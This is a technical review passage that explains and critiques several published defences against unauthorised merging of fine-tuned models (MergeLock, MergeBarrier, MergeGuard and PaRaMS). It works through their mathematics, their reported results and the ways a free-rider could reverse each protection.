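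In exact arithmetic, any invertible A leaves the attention score unchanged, but computers round numbers, and some matrices magnify the rounding errors. A matrix's condition number, the ratio of the most to the least it can stretch a vector, measures this risk. Suppose A has the nearly identical rows (1, 1) and (1, 1.01). The query (2, 1) becomes (3, 3.01) and the key (3, 4) becomes (−97, 100). Their dot product is still −291 + 301 = 10, but it is now a small difference between two large numbers. The 16-bit format bfloat16, common for language models, has no number between 3 and 3.015625, so it stores 3.01 as 3.015625 and the score becomes 10.56 instead of 10.

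Wang and colleagues do not address this problem in the main text or the appendices. They rely on the algebra, which is correct but does not account for rounding. They do not report condition numbers, how they draw R, or the precision at which they store the protected weights, and none of their tables gives the standalone accuracy of a protected model.

The risk depends on the choice of R. If its entries were independent Gaussian numbers, a typical 64 × 64 matrix would have a condition number of a few hundred, and the worst of 288 matrices would probably reach the tens of thousands. That should do little harm in 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps about seven significant digits, but it could noticeably damage some heads in 16-bit formats. *Your Query Is My Key* (2026) cites a paper by Wang and Wang, which found that valid transformations of this kind preserve a model's outputs to machine precision.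 This is reassuring about the method in general, but it doesn't rule out damage from a badly conditioned A in a 16-bit model. An owner can avoid the problem by discarding badly conditioned matrices and drawing new ones, or by choosing a rotation for R. Rotations don't stretch vectors, so the condition number of A would then depend only on the scaling factors in D.

### Merged accuracy on images and text

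Wang and colleagues tested MergeLock on the seven image datasets that Wei and colleagues used for PaRaMS, plus SUN397, a set of photographs of 397 kinds of scene. They fine-tuned a small CLIP model on each dataset and merged the models in pairs by task arithmetic, protecting one model in each pair. The table gives the merged model's accuracy on the two tasks, averaged over the protected model's seven partners. The last column shows the result of their attempt to undo the protection with a rotation.

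| Protected model | Unprotected | PaRaMS | MergeLock | MergeLock after rotation fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN397 (scenes) | 78.1% | 5.9% | 3.8% | 5.4% |
| Cars | 77.7% | 5.4% | 3.4% | 6.2% |
| RESISC45 (aerial) | 87.6% | 11.6% | 3.5% | 8.7% |
| EuroSAT (satellite) | 90.7% | 15.4% | 10.0% | 11.2% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 88.9% | 15.3% | 8.4% | 15.2% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 88.4% | 9.9% | 4.5% | 10.4% |
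| MNIST (digits) | 90.8% | 10.8% | 7.1% | 22.5% |
| DTD (textures) | 78.3% | 7.6% | 4.5% | 7.2% |

For the SUN397 model, random guessing would average about 2.8%, so a merge with the protected model is close to worthless under either MergeLock or PaRaMS. MergeLock lowers accuracy slightly more in every row, but a free-rider would discard a model with 5.9% accuracy as readily as one with 3.8%.

Changing the merging coefficient, the merging method or the model size did not restore accuracy. When Wang and colleagues varied the coefficient for the protected SUN397 model, average accuracy stayed between about 2% and 5%. Protecting that model cut average accuracy from 87.1% to 2.7% with a larger CLIP model. With the small one, accuracy fell from 81.3% to 3.0% under TIES and from 79.0% to 3.3% under AdaMerging. They also measured the loss along the straight line between two models for four pairs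 of datasets. The loss stayed low for ordinary pairs but rose sharply along almost the whole line when one model was protected, so the protected model had left the shared basin.

For text, they used Flan-T5, a language model with an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the answer. They fine-tuned it on eight tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests, and merged the resulting models in pairs. MergeLock changed only the self-attention layers, in which the tokens of one text attend to each other. It did not change the cross-attention layers, through which the decoder reads the encoder's output. Merges without MergeLock averaged between 79.0% and 88.3%, depending on which model was to be protected, while merges with a protected model scored 0.0% in nearly every case.

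A score of zero is worse than guessing would give, because most GLUE tasks have only two or three possible answers. Flan-T5 writes its answers as text, so the merged model had presumably stopped producing recognisable ones. The result is good evidence that changing self-attention alone can wreck a merged language model, though Flan-T5 is small and old by current standards.

Like PaRaMS, MergeLock suits full weights better than adapters. Multiplying by A changes the base model's weights as well as the fine-tuned update, so the difference from the base model is no longer low-rank and does not fit in an adapter. *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape* (2026) compares its own, later defence with a version of MergeLock that transforms the full weights and then fits a new adapter to their difference from the base model. The new adapter can hold only the largest components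 of the difference, so the matrices no longer cancel exactly.

### Distance from the base model

Wang and colleagues explain MergeLock's advantage over PaRaMS by how far each method moves the weights. After MergeLock, the SUN397 model's query and key matrices were an average distance of 270.3 from the base model's, compared with 20.1 after PaRaMS and 0.3 after ordinary fine-tuning. For the value and output matrices, the average distance was 114.9 after MergeLock and 9.6 after PaRaMS.

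A large distance helps explain why a direct merge fails, but it is poor evidence that the protection is hard to remove. For example, an owner could multiply every query weight by 1,000 and divide every key weight by 1,000. The distance would be enormous, but a free-rider could undo the change by estimating a single number.

### The rotation test

Wang and colleagues did try to undo MergeLock before merging. They borrowed a method from Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers*, who had developed it to make ordinary models merge better. It looks for the rotation S that brings one model's queries and keys as close as possible to another's:

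minimise over rotations S: ‖Ŵ_Q S − W_Q‖² + ‖Ŵ_K S − W_K‖²

Here Ŵ_Q and Ŵ_K are the protected weights of one head, and W_Q and W_K are that head's weights in the free-rider's own model. The same S can multiply both matrices because a rotation's inverse is its transpose.

As in the derivation for PaRaMS, multiplying out the squares leaves only one term that depends on the choice. A rotation doesn't change the size of a matrix, so the best S is the one that maximises the overlap between the two models. Its formula has been standard since 1976, when Wolfgang Kabsch published it for crystallography. The free-rider computes

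M = Ŵ_Qᵀ W_Q + Ŵ_Kᵀ W_K

and splits it by singular value decomposition into M = UΣVᵀ, where U and V are rotations and Σ is diagonal. The answer is S = UVᵀ. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, matching two whole models took between 1.6 and 3.5 seconds.

The fit barely helped against MergeLock, raising average merged accuracy for the SUN397 model from 3.8% to 5.4%. Against PaRaMS, Wang and colleagues used the attack that Wei and colleagues had designed for it, and accuracy rose from 5.9% to 77.8%, almost the unprotected level. Wang and colleagues concluded that nobody could recover a model protected by MergeLock without data or substantial computation.

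The test does not support that conclusion, because it searches only among rotations and the secret matrix is not a rotation. In the earlier single-number example, scaling by 10 turned a query weight of 2 into 20 and a key weight of 3 into 0.3. With one coordinate, the only "rotations" are multiplication by 1 and by −1, and neither turns 20 back into 2. The rotation test would therefore make this protection look unbreakable, although dividing by 10 removes it. PaRaMS's attention scaling would pass the same test for the same reason. The comparison between the two defences is uneven because only PaRaMS was tested against an attack that could represent its secret.

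The distances are consistent with this explanation. Fitting a rotation reduced the average query-key distance only from 270.3 to 237.5, and if A has made the weights much larger, no rotation can shrink them. Zhang and colleagues also fit one overall scaling factor after the rotation. Wang and colleagues do not mention using this step, but it would not have been enough anyway, since D scales every coordinate differently.

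Even so, the fit recovered more accuracy in some merges than it did on average. When the protected SVHN model was merged with the MNIST model, accuracy reached 60.8% after the fit, compared with 12.9% before it and 96.1% without protection. Both models classify digits, which may have helped.

Searching all invertible matrices is harder than fitting a rotation, but feasible. Tran and colleagues start from the best rotation and improve it by gradient descent over all invertible matrices, using only the weights. They tested this on small transformers whose first attention layer they had reset and retrained, measuring the rise in loss between pairs of these models. Rotations alone cut the rise to 10–16% of its original size, and the full search cut it to 7–12%. Rotations did nearly as well as the full search because nobody had deliberately stretched these models' weights.

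A more basic reason to doubt that A hides much is that it cancels in the product W_Q W_Kᵀ, so anyone can multiply the published matrices and get exactly the product that the unprotected model would have given. A hides only how the original weights divided that product between queries and keys. The base model closely approximates that division, because fine-tuning hardly changed it. Guo and colleagues later used the base model to fit a general matrix by least squares, which raised average merged accuracy from 5.10% to 66.39%, compared with 67.23% without protection.

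A free-rider could also try ignoring the protected attention weights and merging only the updates to the feed-forward layers, which MergeLock leaves unchanged. These layers typically hold about two thirds of a block's weights, and merging them needs no realignment if the attention weights come from the free-rider's own model. The merged model would lose whatever the owner's model had learned in attention, and Wang and colleagues did not test how much of the owner's model's performance it would keep.

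### A key for authorised users

An owner can let chosen users merge a protected model by giving them the matrices A and B as a secret key, which the MergeLock paper presents as an advantage. These users multiply the published query weights by A⁻¹ and the key weights by Aᵀ, do the same with B for the values and outputs, and recover the original fine-tuned weights apart from rounding. The public can then run the model, while paying partners can also merge it.

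Wang and colleagues mention this idea in one sentence and don't test it. In the image half of the small CLIP model, the 288 matrices contain about 1.2 million numbers, a little over 1% of the number of weights. If the owner generated the matrices from a random seed, the seed alone could serve as the key. The practical gain is modest, since the owner could send partners the original weights instead. Sending the key saves partners a second large download and lets everyone start from the same public file.

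The restored weights are not tied to the person who received the key. Any partner can publish them or pass the key on, and the owner cannot revoke a key for a file that people have already downloaded. PaRaMS would allow the same arrangement. With either method, protecting the key is useful only if outsiders cannot work out an adequate substitute from the public weights, but they can do so with the least-squares fit.

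## MergeBarrier: rotating attention weights and rewriting feed-forward layers

MergeBarrier changes both a model's weights and its architecture, whereas PaRaMS and MergeLock change only the weights. Li and colleagues designed it for large language models, released it in November 2025 and published it at the AI conference AAAI in 2026. In attention, it multiplies the query and key weights by an orthogonal matrix. In the feed-forward layers, it replaces the activation function with a polynomial, so that the second weight matrix no longer appears in the published file. Li and colleagues say that the method fully preserves the model's performance and that recovering the hidden feed-forward weights is computationally infeasible.

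### Reversing the main directions of the queries

An orthogonal matrix P rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths, and its inverse is its transpose. The owner publishes W_Q P and W_K P in place of W_Q and W_K, and P cancels when queries are multiplied by keys, as A does in MergeLock. Each head gets its own P, and the value and output matrices are unchanged.

Li and colleagues look for the P that does most damage when a free-rider averages the protected weights with the originals. The averaged weights have the product

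W_Q × (2I + P + Pᵀ)/4 × W_Kᵀ

If P rotates two coordinates by an angle φ, averaging multiplies their contribution to the attention score by (1 + cos φ)/2. A rotation of 90° halves the contribution and one of 180° removes it. With PaRaMS's scaling, averaging instead increases the contribution of the scaled coordinates.

To make the search manageable, Li and colleagues replace this objective with a simpler one, the distance that P moves the weights:

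maximise over P: ‖W_Q(P − I)‖² + ‖W_K(P − I)‖²

The answer is P = −I, which reverses the sign of every query and key weight. Averaging the reversed weights with the originals gives exactly zero, so the merged head spreads its attention evenly over all tokens. Li and colleagues reject this choice because it "would expose real model weights". A free-rider who compared the protected model with the base model would see that every sign had flipped, and would flip them back.

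They settle for reversing only some directions. The eigenvectors of W_QᵀW_Q are perpendicular directions in the space of queries, and each eigenvalue measures how much of the query weights' total size lies along its direction. The owner reverses the k directions with the largest eigenvalues and leaves the rest alone. If U_k is the matrix with those directions as columns, then

P = I − 2U_kU_kᵀ

In the two-coordinate head from the earlier examples, the query is (2, 1) and the keys are (3, 4) and (1, 10), with scores of 10 and 12. Suppose the first coordinate is the main direction. The protected query is then (−2, 1) and the protected keys are (−3, 4) and (−1, 10), which give the same scores. Averaging these with the originals cancels the first coordinate and changes the scores to 4 and 10. The second token's share of the attention rises from about 80% to almost 99%.

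This compromise hides less than it seems to. Reversing a matrix's eigenvectors doesn't change which directions they are, so the published weights satisfy

(W_Q P)ᵀ(W_Q P) = W_QᵀW_Q

A free-rider can compute the same directions from the published file. The only remaining secret is k, which has at most 128 possible values for a head of LLaMA-2-13B, the base model in the paper's experiments. The free-rider can try every value and keep the one that brings the weights closest to the base model's.

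### Turning the second matrix into polynomial coefficients

In the feed-forward layers, the activation function σ prevents the owner from mixing neurons. MergeBarrier therefore removes σ using TaylorMLP, a technique that *Taylor Unswift* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2024) introduced to let people try a language model without receiving its original weights.

A Taylor expansion approximates a smooth function near a chosen point by a polynomial, whose coefficients come from the function's derivatives at that point. For a neuron with input z and constant offset b, the expansion around z₀ is

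σ(z + b) ≈ σ(z₀ + b) + σ′(z₀ + b)(z − z₀) + σ″(z₀ + b)(z − z₀)²/2 + …

The layer would normally multiply σ(z + b) by an outgoing weight w from the matrix W₂. The owner does this multiplication in advance and publishes only the results:

c_n = w × σ⁽ⁿ⁾(z₀ + b)/n!  for n = 0, 1, …, N

where σ⁽ⁿ⁾ is the nth derivative. The user computes z with the first matrix, which the owner still publishes, and then evaluates the polynomial in z − z₀. (Li and colleagues print the powers as z₀ − z, which would give every odd-order term the wrong sign.) They place z₀ midway between the smallest and largest inputs that the neuron receives on training examples.

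LLaMA's activation function is SiLU(u) = u/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), whose expansion around zero begins u/2 + u²/4 − u⁴/48. If the outgoing weight is 3, the owner publishes the coefficients 0, 1.5, 0.75, 0 and −0.0625. For an input of 1, the resulting polynomial gives 2.188, compared with 2.193 from the original neuron.

The approximation can be very inaccurate for inputs further from zero. At u = 4, SiLU is 3.93, but the polynomials of order 2, 4, 6 and 8 give 6.0, 0.7, 9.2 and −4.6. Adding terms increases the error because this series converges only for inputs within π of zero. Wang, Chuang and colleagues state that the expansion converges to the original function for every input, which is true for GELU, another common activation function, but not for SiLU.

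In practice their approximation worked well, presumably because most inputs stayed within range. They rewrote about 70% of the second feed-forward matrix in each layer of Llama-3-8B and measured average accuracy on four benchmarks. The original model scored 0.440, and the rewritten one scored 0.207 with an order-0 approximation, 0.434 at order 2 and 0.440 at order 4.

The rewriting makes the model slower and larger. Llama-3-8B took 4.32 times as long to generate each token at order 4 and 10.45 times as long at order 8. Wang, Chuang and colleagues wanted this slowdown because it gives serious users a reason to ask the owner for the real weights. It has no such benefit for an owner who wants people to use the model freely.

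Li and colleagues say that the effect on speed is minimal because a computer can compute all the orders in parallel, but they give no measurements and do not say which order they used. Parallel computation doesn't reduce the number of coefficients the computer has to read from memory, and those reads often limit speed when a model generates one token at a time. LLaMA's feed-forward layers also have a gate (a second set of inputs that multiplies the activations), which Li and colleagues' formula omits. With the gate, an expansion of order N replaces W₂ with N + 1 matrices of the same size. In LLaMA-2-13B the W₂ matrices hold about 2.8 billion weights, so an expansion of order 4 would enlarge the model from 13 billion parameters to about 24 billion. Users would also need software that can evaluate the polynomials.

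### Tests on LLaMA-2-13B

Li and colleagues tested MergeBarrier on three public fine-tunes of LLaMA-2-13B: the instruction-following model WizardLM, WizardMath, and a model trained on the Code Alpaca programming examples. They protected one model at a time, merged it with one or both of the others, and tested the merged model only on the protected model's task. For WizardMath, the task was GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

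The paper's free-rider knows that the polynomial layers can't be merged directly and replaces them with the base model's feed-forward layers. The table gives the merged model's accuracy on GSM8K when WizardMath is protected by the full defence and by each half alone.

| Merge | Unprotected | Attention only | Feed-forward only | Full MergeBarrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic, with WizardLM | 62.17% | 21.20% | 56.12% | 0.00% |
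| Task arithmetic, with the code model | 58.38% | 13.26% | 49.83% | 0.00% |
| Task arithmetic, all three models | 59.82% | 25.35% | 42.56% | 5.11% |
| TIES, with the code model | 63.76% | 44.22% | 61.33% | 6.94% |
| TIES, all three models | 67.55% | 49.18% | 52.12% | 9.81% |
| DARE and TIES, all three models | 49.05% | 35.93% | 43.04% | 13.81% |

The other two tasks showed the same pattern. When the free-rider merged WizardLM and the code model by task arithmetic, WizardLM's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction-following, fell from 40.85% to 0.16%. The code model's success rate on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, fell from 35.60% to zero.

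Across all tasks and merging methods, unprotected merges scored on average 8.27 times as high as merges with the full defence. Merges with only the feed-forward half still scored 7.19 times as high, so the polynomials do little by themselves. A free-rider who swaps in the base model's feed-forward layers loses what fine-tuning changed there but keeps most of the skill. The attention half alone does more, lowering the ratio to 3.79. Together, the two halves lower scores far more than their separate effects would suggest, and Li and colleagues do not explain why.

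The protected models worked almost as well as the originals when used alone. WizardMath went from 58.76% to 57.88% on GSM8K, a difference of about 12 problems out of 1,319. WizardLM went from 45.59% to 45.53% on AlpacaEval, and the code model stayed at 27.80% on MBPP. Li and colleagues also measured how much the loss rises when the weights change slightly, as they do when users compress a model to lower precision. This sensitivity rose by only 0.01 or 0.02.

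In a further test, the free-rider had some labelled data and fine-tuned the merged model on it. Merges with MergeBarrier improved only slightly as the amount of data grew, while a little fine-tuning restored much of the performance of merges with TaylorMLP. This suggests that a merge damaged by MergeBarrier is a poor starting point for training. A free-rider with labelled data would probably get better results by fine-tuning the base model, which is undamaged.

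The security results depend on a free-rider who does not try to undo the attention half. Li and colleagues let the free-rider use the base model to undo PaRaMS, after which merges of PaRaMS-protected models scored almost as high as unprotected ones and 8.15 times as high as merges of MergeBarrier-protected models. They did not try the same against their own matrix P. P is an orthogonal matrix, which is what the rotation fit that failed against MergeLock looks for. Guo and colleagues later used the base model to undo the attention half, which raised the average score of merged Qwen2-7B models from 15.80 to 47.09, compared with 49.10 without protection.

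As with MergeLock, the free-rider could also leave out the protected attention weights by using the base model's query and key matrices instead. The merged model could still include the owner's updates to the value and output matrices, but Li and colleagues did not test how much of the owner's model's skill it would retain.

### The Learning With Errors claim

Li and colleagues argue that a free-rider cannot recover the original weights from the polynomial coefficients, even with access to the base model. They say this task reduces to Learning With Errors, a problem that underlies much of modern cryptography and that they call NP-hard.

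In Learning With Errors, all arithmetic is modulo some whole number q, which means keeping only the remainder after division by q. The secret is a list s of n whole numbers. The solver receives many random lists a, each with the value

a · s + e (mod q)

where e is a small random error. For example, let q = 17 and s = (3, 5). The list a = (4, 9) gives 12 + 45 = 57, which leaves a remainder of 6, and an error of 1 turns this into 7. Without errors, the solver could find s from about n such equations by ordinary elimination. With errors, each step of the elimination adds errors together until they swamp the answer.

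The evidence that this is hard comes from problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In *On Lattices, Learning with Errors, Random Linear Codes, and Cryptography* (first presented in 2005; 2024 version), Regev proved that an efficient solver for Learning With Errors would give an efficient quantum algorithm for two lattice problems, even in their hardest cases. One is to estimate the shortest distance between any two grid points. Regev called the result a "strong indication" of hardness. Chris Peikert later found a version of the proof that needs no quantum computer.

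NP-hardness is a stronger property. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. *Quantum and Classical Algorithms for Bounded Distance Decoding* (2022) explains that finding the shortest step exactly is NP-hard, under a kind of proof that uses randomness, but that Learning With Errors rests on an approximate version, in which the estimate may be wrong by a factor larger than the number of dimensions. Nobody has shown that version to be NP-hard, and a proof would imply, surprisingly, that the complexity classes NP and coNP are the same. It is therefore a mistake to call Learning With Errors NP-hard, although its hardness is a well-supported assumption, which is enough for cryptographers.

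The more serious problem is that Li and colleagues do not connect it to their defence. To prove that recovering weights is hard, they would have to show how to turn any Learning With Errors problem into a weight-recovery problem. A fast way of recovering weights would then also solve Learning With Errors. Their appendix goes in the other direction. It writes the free-rider's task as

D W + ε = Ŵ

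where Ŵ holds the published coefficients, W the original weights, D is a diagonal matrix of Taylor factors and ε is an error, and it identifies this with Learning With Errors. Even a valid reduction in this direction would show only that recovering weights is no harder than Learning With Errors.

The two problems are also not much alike. In Learning With Errors, every equation mixes all the secret numbers, while a diagonal D puts only one of its entries into each equation. The error ε comes from the free-rider's own attempt to fit D and W, not from noise the owner added. Li and colleagues also say the modulus q is large enough to ignore, but without it, a solver with enough equations could find s by ordinary least squares.

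Apart from rounding, each published coefficient is exactly w × σ⁽ⁿ⁾(z₀ + b)/n!, so a free-rider can solve for w. The Taylor remainder, which is the gap between the polynomial and the true activation function, affects the model's outputs but not the coefficients.

Suppose a SiLU neuron has outgoing weights of 3 and −2, and z₀ + b is 0. The owner publishes first-order coefficients of 1.5 and −1 and second-order coefficients of 0.75 and −0.5. Dividing each second-order coefficient by the matching first-order one cancels the outgoing weight and gives 0.5 in both cases. This ratio depends only on z₀ + b, so the free-rider can solve for z₀ + b, using the higher orders or the base model to choose if more than one value fits. The derivative of SiLU at 0 is 0.5, and dividing 1.5 and −1 by 0.5 recovers the original weights, 3 and −2.

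A neuron with m outgoing weights has only m + 1 unknowns, the weights and b, and every order of the polynomial supplies m equations, although Li and colleagues describe this system as having more unknowns than equations. The system is even easier to solve for LLaMA, whose feed-forward layers have no offsets, so the Taylor factors depend only on z₀. The owner has to publish z₀ for anyone to run the model, so a free-rider can compute the factors and divide by them.

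The appendix also argues that the Taylor remainder provides differential privacy, which limits what anyone can learn about individual training examples. The argument assumes that the remainder behaves like random Gaussian noise, but the same input always produces the same remainder, so the guarantee doesn't follow.

### Rotary position encoding

The proof that P leaves attention unchanged has a different gap. It multiplies W_Q directly by W_Kᵀ, but LLaMA and most other current language models apply a rotation between the two matrices to encode token positions (rotary position embeddings, or RoPE).

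Attention scores need to depend on where tokens are as well as what they contain. Rotary position encoding does this by splitting the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotating each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. A head of LLaMA-2-13B has 64 pairs, the fastest of which turns by 57° per token and the slowest by about 7° per 1,000 tokens.

Let R_m be the matrix that applies all these rotations for position m. A query q at position m and a key k at position n have the score

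(q R_m)(k R_n)ᵀ = q R_{m−n} kᵀ

so only the distance between the tokens matters. Now suppose an owner protects the head with an invertible matrix A, publishing weights that produce the query qA and the key k(A⁻¹)ᵀ. The score becomes

q A R_{m−n} A⁻¹ kᵀ

A and A⁻¹ are no longer next to each other. For the score to stay the same for every query and key, the owner needs A R_{m−n} A⁻¹ = R_{m−n}, or

A R_{m−n} = R_{m−n} A  for every distance m − n

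In other words, A must commute with all the position rotations.

Otherwise the score can change, as the two-coordinate head shows. Suppose the distance between two tokens corresponds to a quarter-turn that takes the query (2, 1) to (1, −2). With the key (3, 4), the score is 3 − 8 = −5. If P reverses the first coordinate, the protected query is (−2, 1), and the same quarter-turn takes it to (1, 2). The protected key is (−3, 4), so the score is −3 + 8 = 5 instead of −5.

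To pass the test, A cannot mix coordinates from different pairs, because the pairs turn at different speeds. Within each pair, A can only rotate and rescale, because no other transformation commutes with every rotation. This leaves two free numbers per pair, or 128 for a head of LLaMA-2-13B, compared with 16,384 for a general matrix. Tran and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, such matrices give the only query-key transformations that preserve a rotary attention layer, apart from reordering the heads. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) derives the same family from the commuting condition.

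P = −I belongs to this family because it rotates every pair by 180°. Li and colleagues use a different matrix, which normally does not belong to it. Their matrix commutes with the rotations only if the directions it reverses fill whole coordinate pairs, and there is no reason to expect the eigenvectors of trained weights to line up that way. Applying MergeBarrier to LLaMA as the paper describes would therefore change the model's outputs.

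Li and colleagues do not mention rotary encoding, and their standalone results are hard to reconcile with the method as written. They may have reversed only a few directions, mostly in pairs of dimensions that rotary encoding turns slowly. Those pairs barely turn over the few hundred tokens of a GSM8K problem, so almost any matrix acting on them alone would nearly commute with the position rotations. Alternatively, their code may differ from the paper, for example by applying P after the position rotations. They measured the small drop in accuracy on three models, and the algebra doesn't guarantee it for others.

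Researchers who compress language models have handled this constraint more carefully. *FPTQuant* (2025) transforms queries and keys to reduce accuracy loss at low precision. It builds its matrices from scaled rotations of single pairs of dimensions because general rotations and reflections do not commute with rotary encoding. Research on detecting copied models is less consistent. *Ghost in the Transformer* (2025) presents a block-diagonal query-key transformation as compatible with rotary encoding, but its proof omits the position rotations.

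The constraint applies to the other defences too. On a rotary model, PaRaMS has to use the same scaling factor for both coordinates of a pair. The constraint also rules out nearly all of MergeLock's choices for A, although MergeLock can still mix values and outputs with any invertible matrix because rotary encoding doesn't affect them. Wang and colleagues did not encounter this problem because they tested MergeLock on CLIP and Flan-T5, which do not use rotary encoding.

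An owner can make MergeBarrier satisfy the constraint by rotating each pair through its own secret angle. The free-rider then has to estimate one angle per pair, using two whole columns of weights and the matching columns in the base model. Some newer models restrict the owner further, because they also normalise queries and keys to a standard size and multiply each coordinate by a learned factor. For such models, *WUSH-KV* (2026) finds that the owner can normally only keep or reverse the sign of each pair, and a free-rider can find those signs by comparing the weights with the base model's.

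## MergeGuard: spreading out and weakening the fine-tuned update

*Defending Unauthorized Model Merging via Dual-Stage Weight Protection* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2025) introduces MergeGuard, which changes what the model learns during fine-tuning and then deletes part of the result. Unlike the earlier defences, it does not depend on a transformation that a free-rider could estimate and reverse. The neurons keep the base model's order, and the protected model computes a slightly different function from the one the owner would otherwise have published. The paper came out in November 2025 and appeared at CVPR, a computer vision conference, in 2026.

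### Stage one: a penalty on large weights

Because methods such as TIES keep only the largest entries of each update, Chen and colleagues reason that a defender should spread the model's new skill over many small entries, which a merge can more easily dilute or overwrite. They add a penalty to the loss during fine-tuning:

L_total = L_task + α Σ_ℓ ‖θ^(ℓ)‖²

Here θ^(ℓ) denotes the weights of layer ℓ, and α is 0.01. Squaring penalizes concentrating the same total in fewer weights. One weight of 4 adds 16 to the sum of squares, while four weights of 1 add only 4 in total.

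However, this is the ordinary L2 penalty that people use against overfitting, and it applies to the weights rather than the update. A base weight of 0.50 that fine-tuning never changes adds 0.25 to the penalty, while a weight that fine-tuning moves from 0 to 0.04 adds only 0.0016. The penalty therefore mostly pulls the base model's own weights towards zero. To spread the update, the owner would have to penalise ‖θ − θ_base‖² instead. The formula also doesn't balance one layer against another, because adding up the squares layer by layer gives the same total as adding them all at once.

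### Stage two: resetting selected weights

The owner then switches off each layer in turn and measures how far accuracy drops. The 10% of layers with the largest drops stay as they are. In the other layers, the owner selects the most significant 10% of the weights, which comes to about 9% of the model if the layers are equal in size. (The paper doesn't define how to rank individual weights.) A mask M has a 1 for each selected weight and a 0 elsewhere, and the owner publishes

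θ̂_def = θ′_def − β M ⊙ τ′_def

where θ′_def and τ′_def are the weights and the update after stage one, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry.

For a model with four base weights, (0.50, −0.30, 0.20, 0.10), stage one might produce the update (0.04, −0.02, 0.02, 0.01). If the mask selects only the first weight and β is 0.5, stage two changes the update to (0.02, −0.02, 0.02, 0.01). If β is 1, the update becomes (0, −0.02, 0.02, 0.01), and the first published weight is 0.50, as in the base model. Chen and colleagues describe β as a small factor but set it to 1 in their experiments, so stage two undoes the fine-tuning of the selected weights.

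A free-rider can find these weights by looking for entries that match the base model but cannot calculate what the fine-tuned values were. In this respect, MergeGuard is harder to reverse than the earlier defences. It works only if the remaining update is good enough for the owner's users but inadequate for a merge.

### Merged accuracy on images

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-L/14, the larger CLIP model, on the same eight image tasks that Wang and colleagues used for MergeLock. The table gives accuracy on the protected model's task after merging by task arithmetic, apparently with all eight models.

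| Task | Base model, unmerged | Unprotected merge | Stage one only | Stage two only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN397 (scenes) | 68.2% | 73.9% | 76.4% | 75.9% | 54.3% |
| Cars | 77.9% | 82.1% | 72.3% | 77.3% | 38.2% |
| RESISC45 (aerial) | 71.3% | 86.6% | 85.4% | 75.3% | 56.5% |
| EuroSAT (satellite) | 62.7% | 94.1% | 75.1% | 79.8% | 54.9% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 58.5% | 87.9% | 81.2% | 77.9% | 47.3% |
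| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 50.6% | 86.8% | 12.2% | 64.9% | 12.9% |
| MNIST (digits) | 76.4% | 98.9% | 13.4% | 83.6% | 11.4% |
| DTD (textures) | 55.4% | 65.6% | 63.6% | 54.2% | 46.7% |
| Average | 65.1% | 84.5% | 59.9% | 73.6% | 40.3% |

The paper's main example is GTSRB, where the merged model's accuracy fell from 86.78% to 12.91% (the introduction gives 12.19%). With both stages applied, the merged model did worse than the base model on every task, so a free-rider would have gained none of these skills by merging.

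The two stages seem to work in different ways. Stage two alone never lowered accuracy much below the base model's, as one would expect from deleting part of an update, since deleting all of it would restore the base model's weights. Stage one alone lowered accuracy on MNIST to 13.4%, compared with the base model's 76.4%, so the merge must have damaged something the base model could already do. On GTSRB and MNIST, stage two added almost nothing to stage one's effect. On the other six tasks, the two stages together had a much larger effect than either had alone.

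The pull towards zero probably explains the damage. If stage one shrinks a base weight from 0.50 to 0.30 while the weights around it adapt, the update is −0.20. A free-rider who adds 0.3 times that update to the base weight gets 0.44, which suits neither the base model nor the protected one. Chen and colleagues don't test this explanation, but their merges of two models fit it. When they averaged a protected model with one other model, accuracy on the free-rider's own task fell to roughly the level of guessing for six of the eight protected models. If the merges had only lacked the owner's skill, that accuracy would not have dropped. It roughly held up with the protected DTD model, whose merges still scored 89.9% on cars and 99.6% on MNIST when those were the free-rider's tasks.

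Other merging methods gave uneven results. Average merged accuracy was 30.8% with plain averaging, 32.6% with TIES and 44.2% with AdaMerging. However, the protected cars model still reached 76.6% under plain averaging, compared with 81.6% without protection. A free-rider who tried all four methods and kept the best one for each task would average 60.8%, below the base model's 65.1%.

Chen and colleagues also present MergeGuard as stronger than PaRaMS, whose merges averaged 63.4% in their tests and reached 96.0% on MNIST. Those PaRaMS figures are hard to believe because Guo and colleagues got an average of 6.05% on the same model and tasks, in line with Wei and colleagues' results. The comparison most likely used a faulty or partial version of PaRaMS. The MergeGuard figures are more dependable, since Guo and colleagues measured a similar average of 43.41% in an independent retest.

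### The cost to the owner and to ordinary users

Chen and colleagues say in the conference abstract that standalone accuracy falls by less than 1.5%, but their results show an average loss of 1.8 percentage points over the eight tasks. The loss was considerably larger on Cars, which fell from 92.39% to 88.29%, and on EuroSAT, which fell from 99.81% to 95.46%. The protected EuroSAT model therefore makes about 24 times as many mistakes. A second table in the paper gives the same merged accuracies but lower standalone figures for three other tasks. RESISC45, for example, is 92.16% there instead of 97.25%. With the lower figures, the average loss is 3.0 points.

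MergeGuard also takes the owner longer to run than PaRaMS, which takes only minutes. Finding the critical layers took between 52 minutes and more than nine hours for the image models, and about six to eight hours on average for language models.

### Language models and image generators

For language models, Chen and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B on AlpacaEval, GSM8K and HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. They left the token embeddings, final normalisation layer and output layer out of stage two because these differ so much in scale between tasks that resetting them can make a model collapse.

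Scores fell most on GSM8K. Gemma 2 dropped from 69.6% to 1.52% after merging, and Mistral from 75.7% to zero under task arithmetic. Merged models skipped steps or got simple sums wrong. On HumanEval, Gemma 2 fell from 64.02% to 21.34%, and many of the merged models' programs contained redundant code or endless loops. Gemma 2 still kept a third of its original HumanEval score, a good deal more than PaRaMS or MergeLock leaves in most of their tests. A multi-step task like GSM8K will also magnify any damage, because one wrong step makes the final answer wrong.

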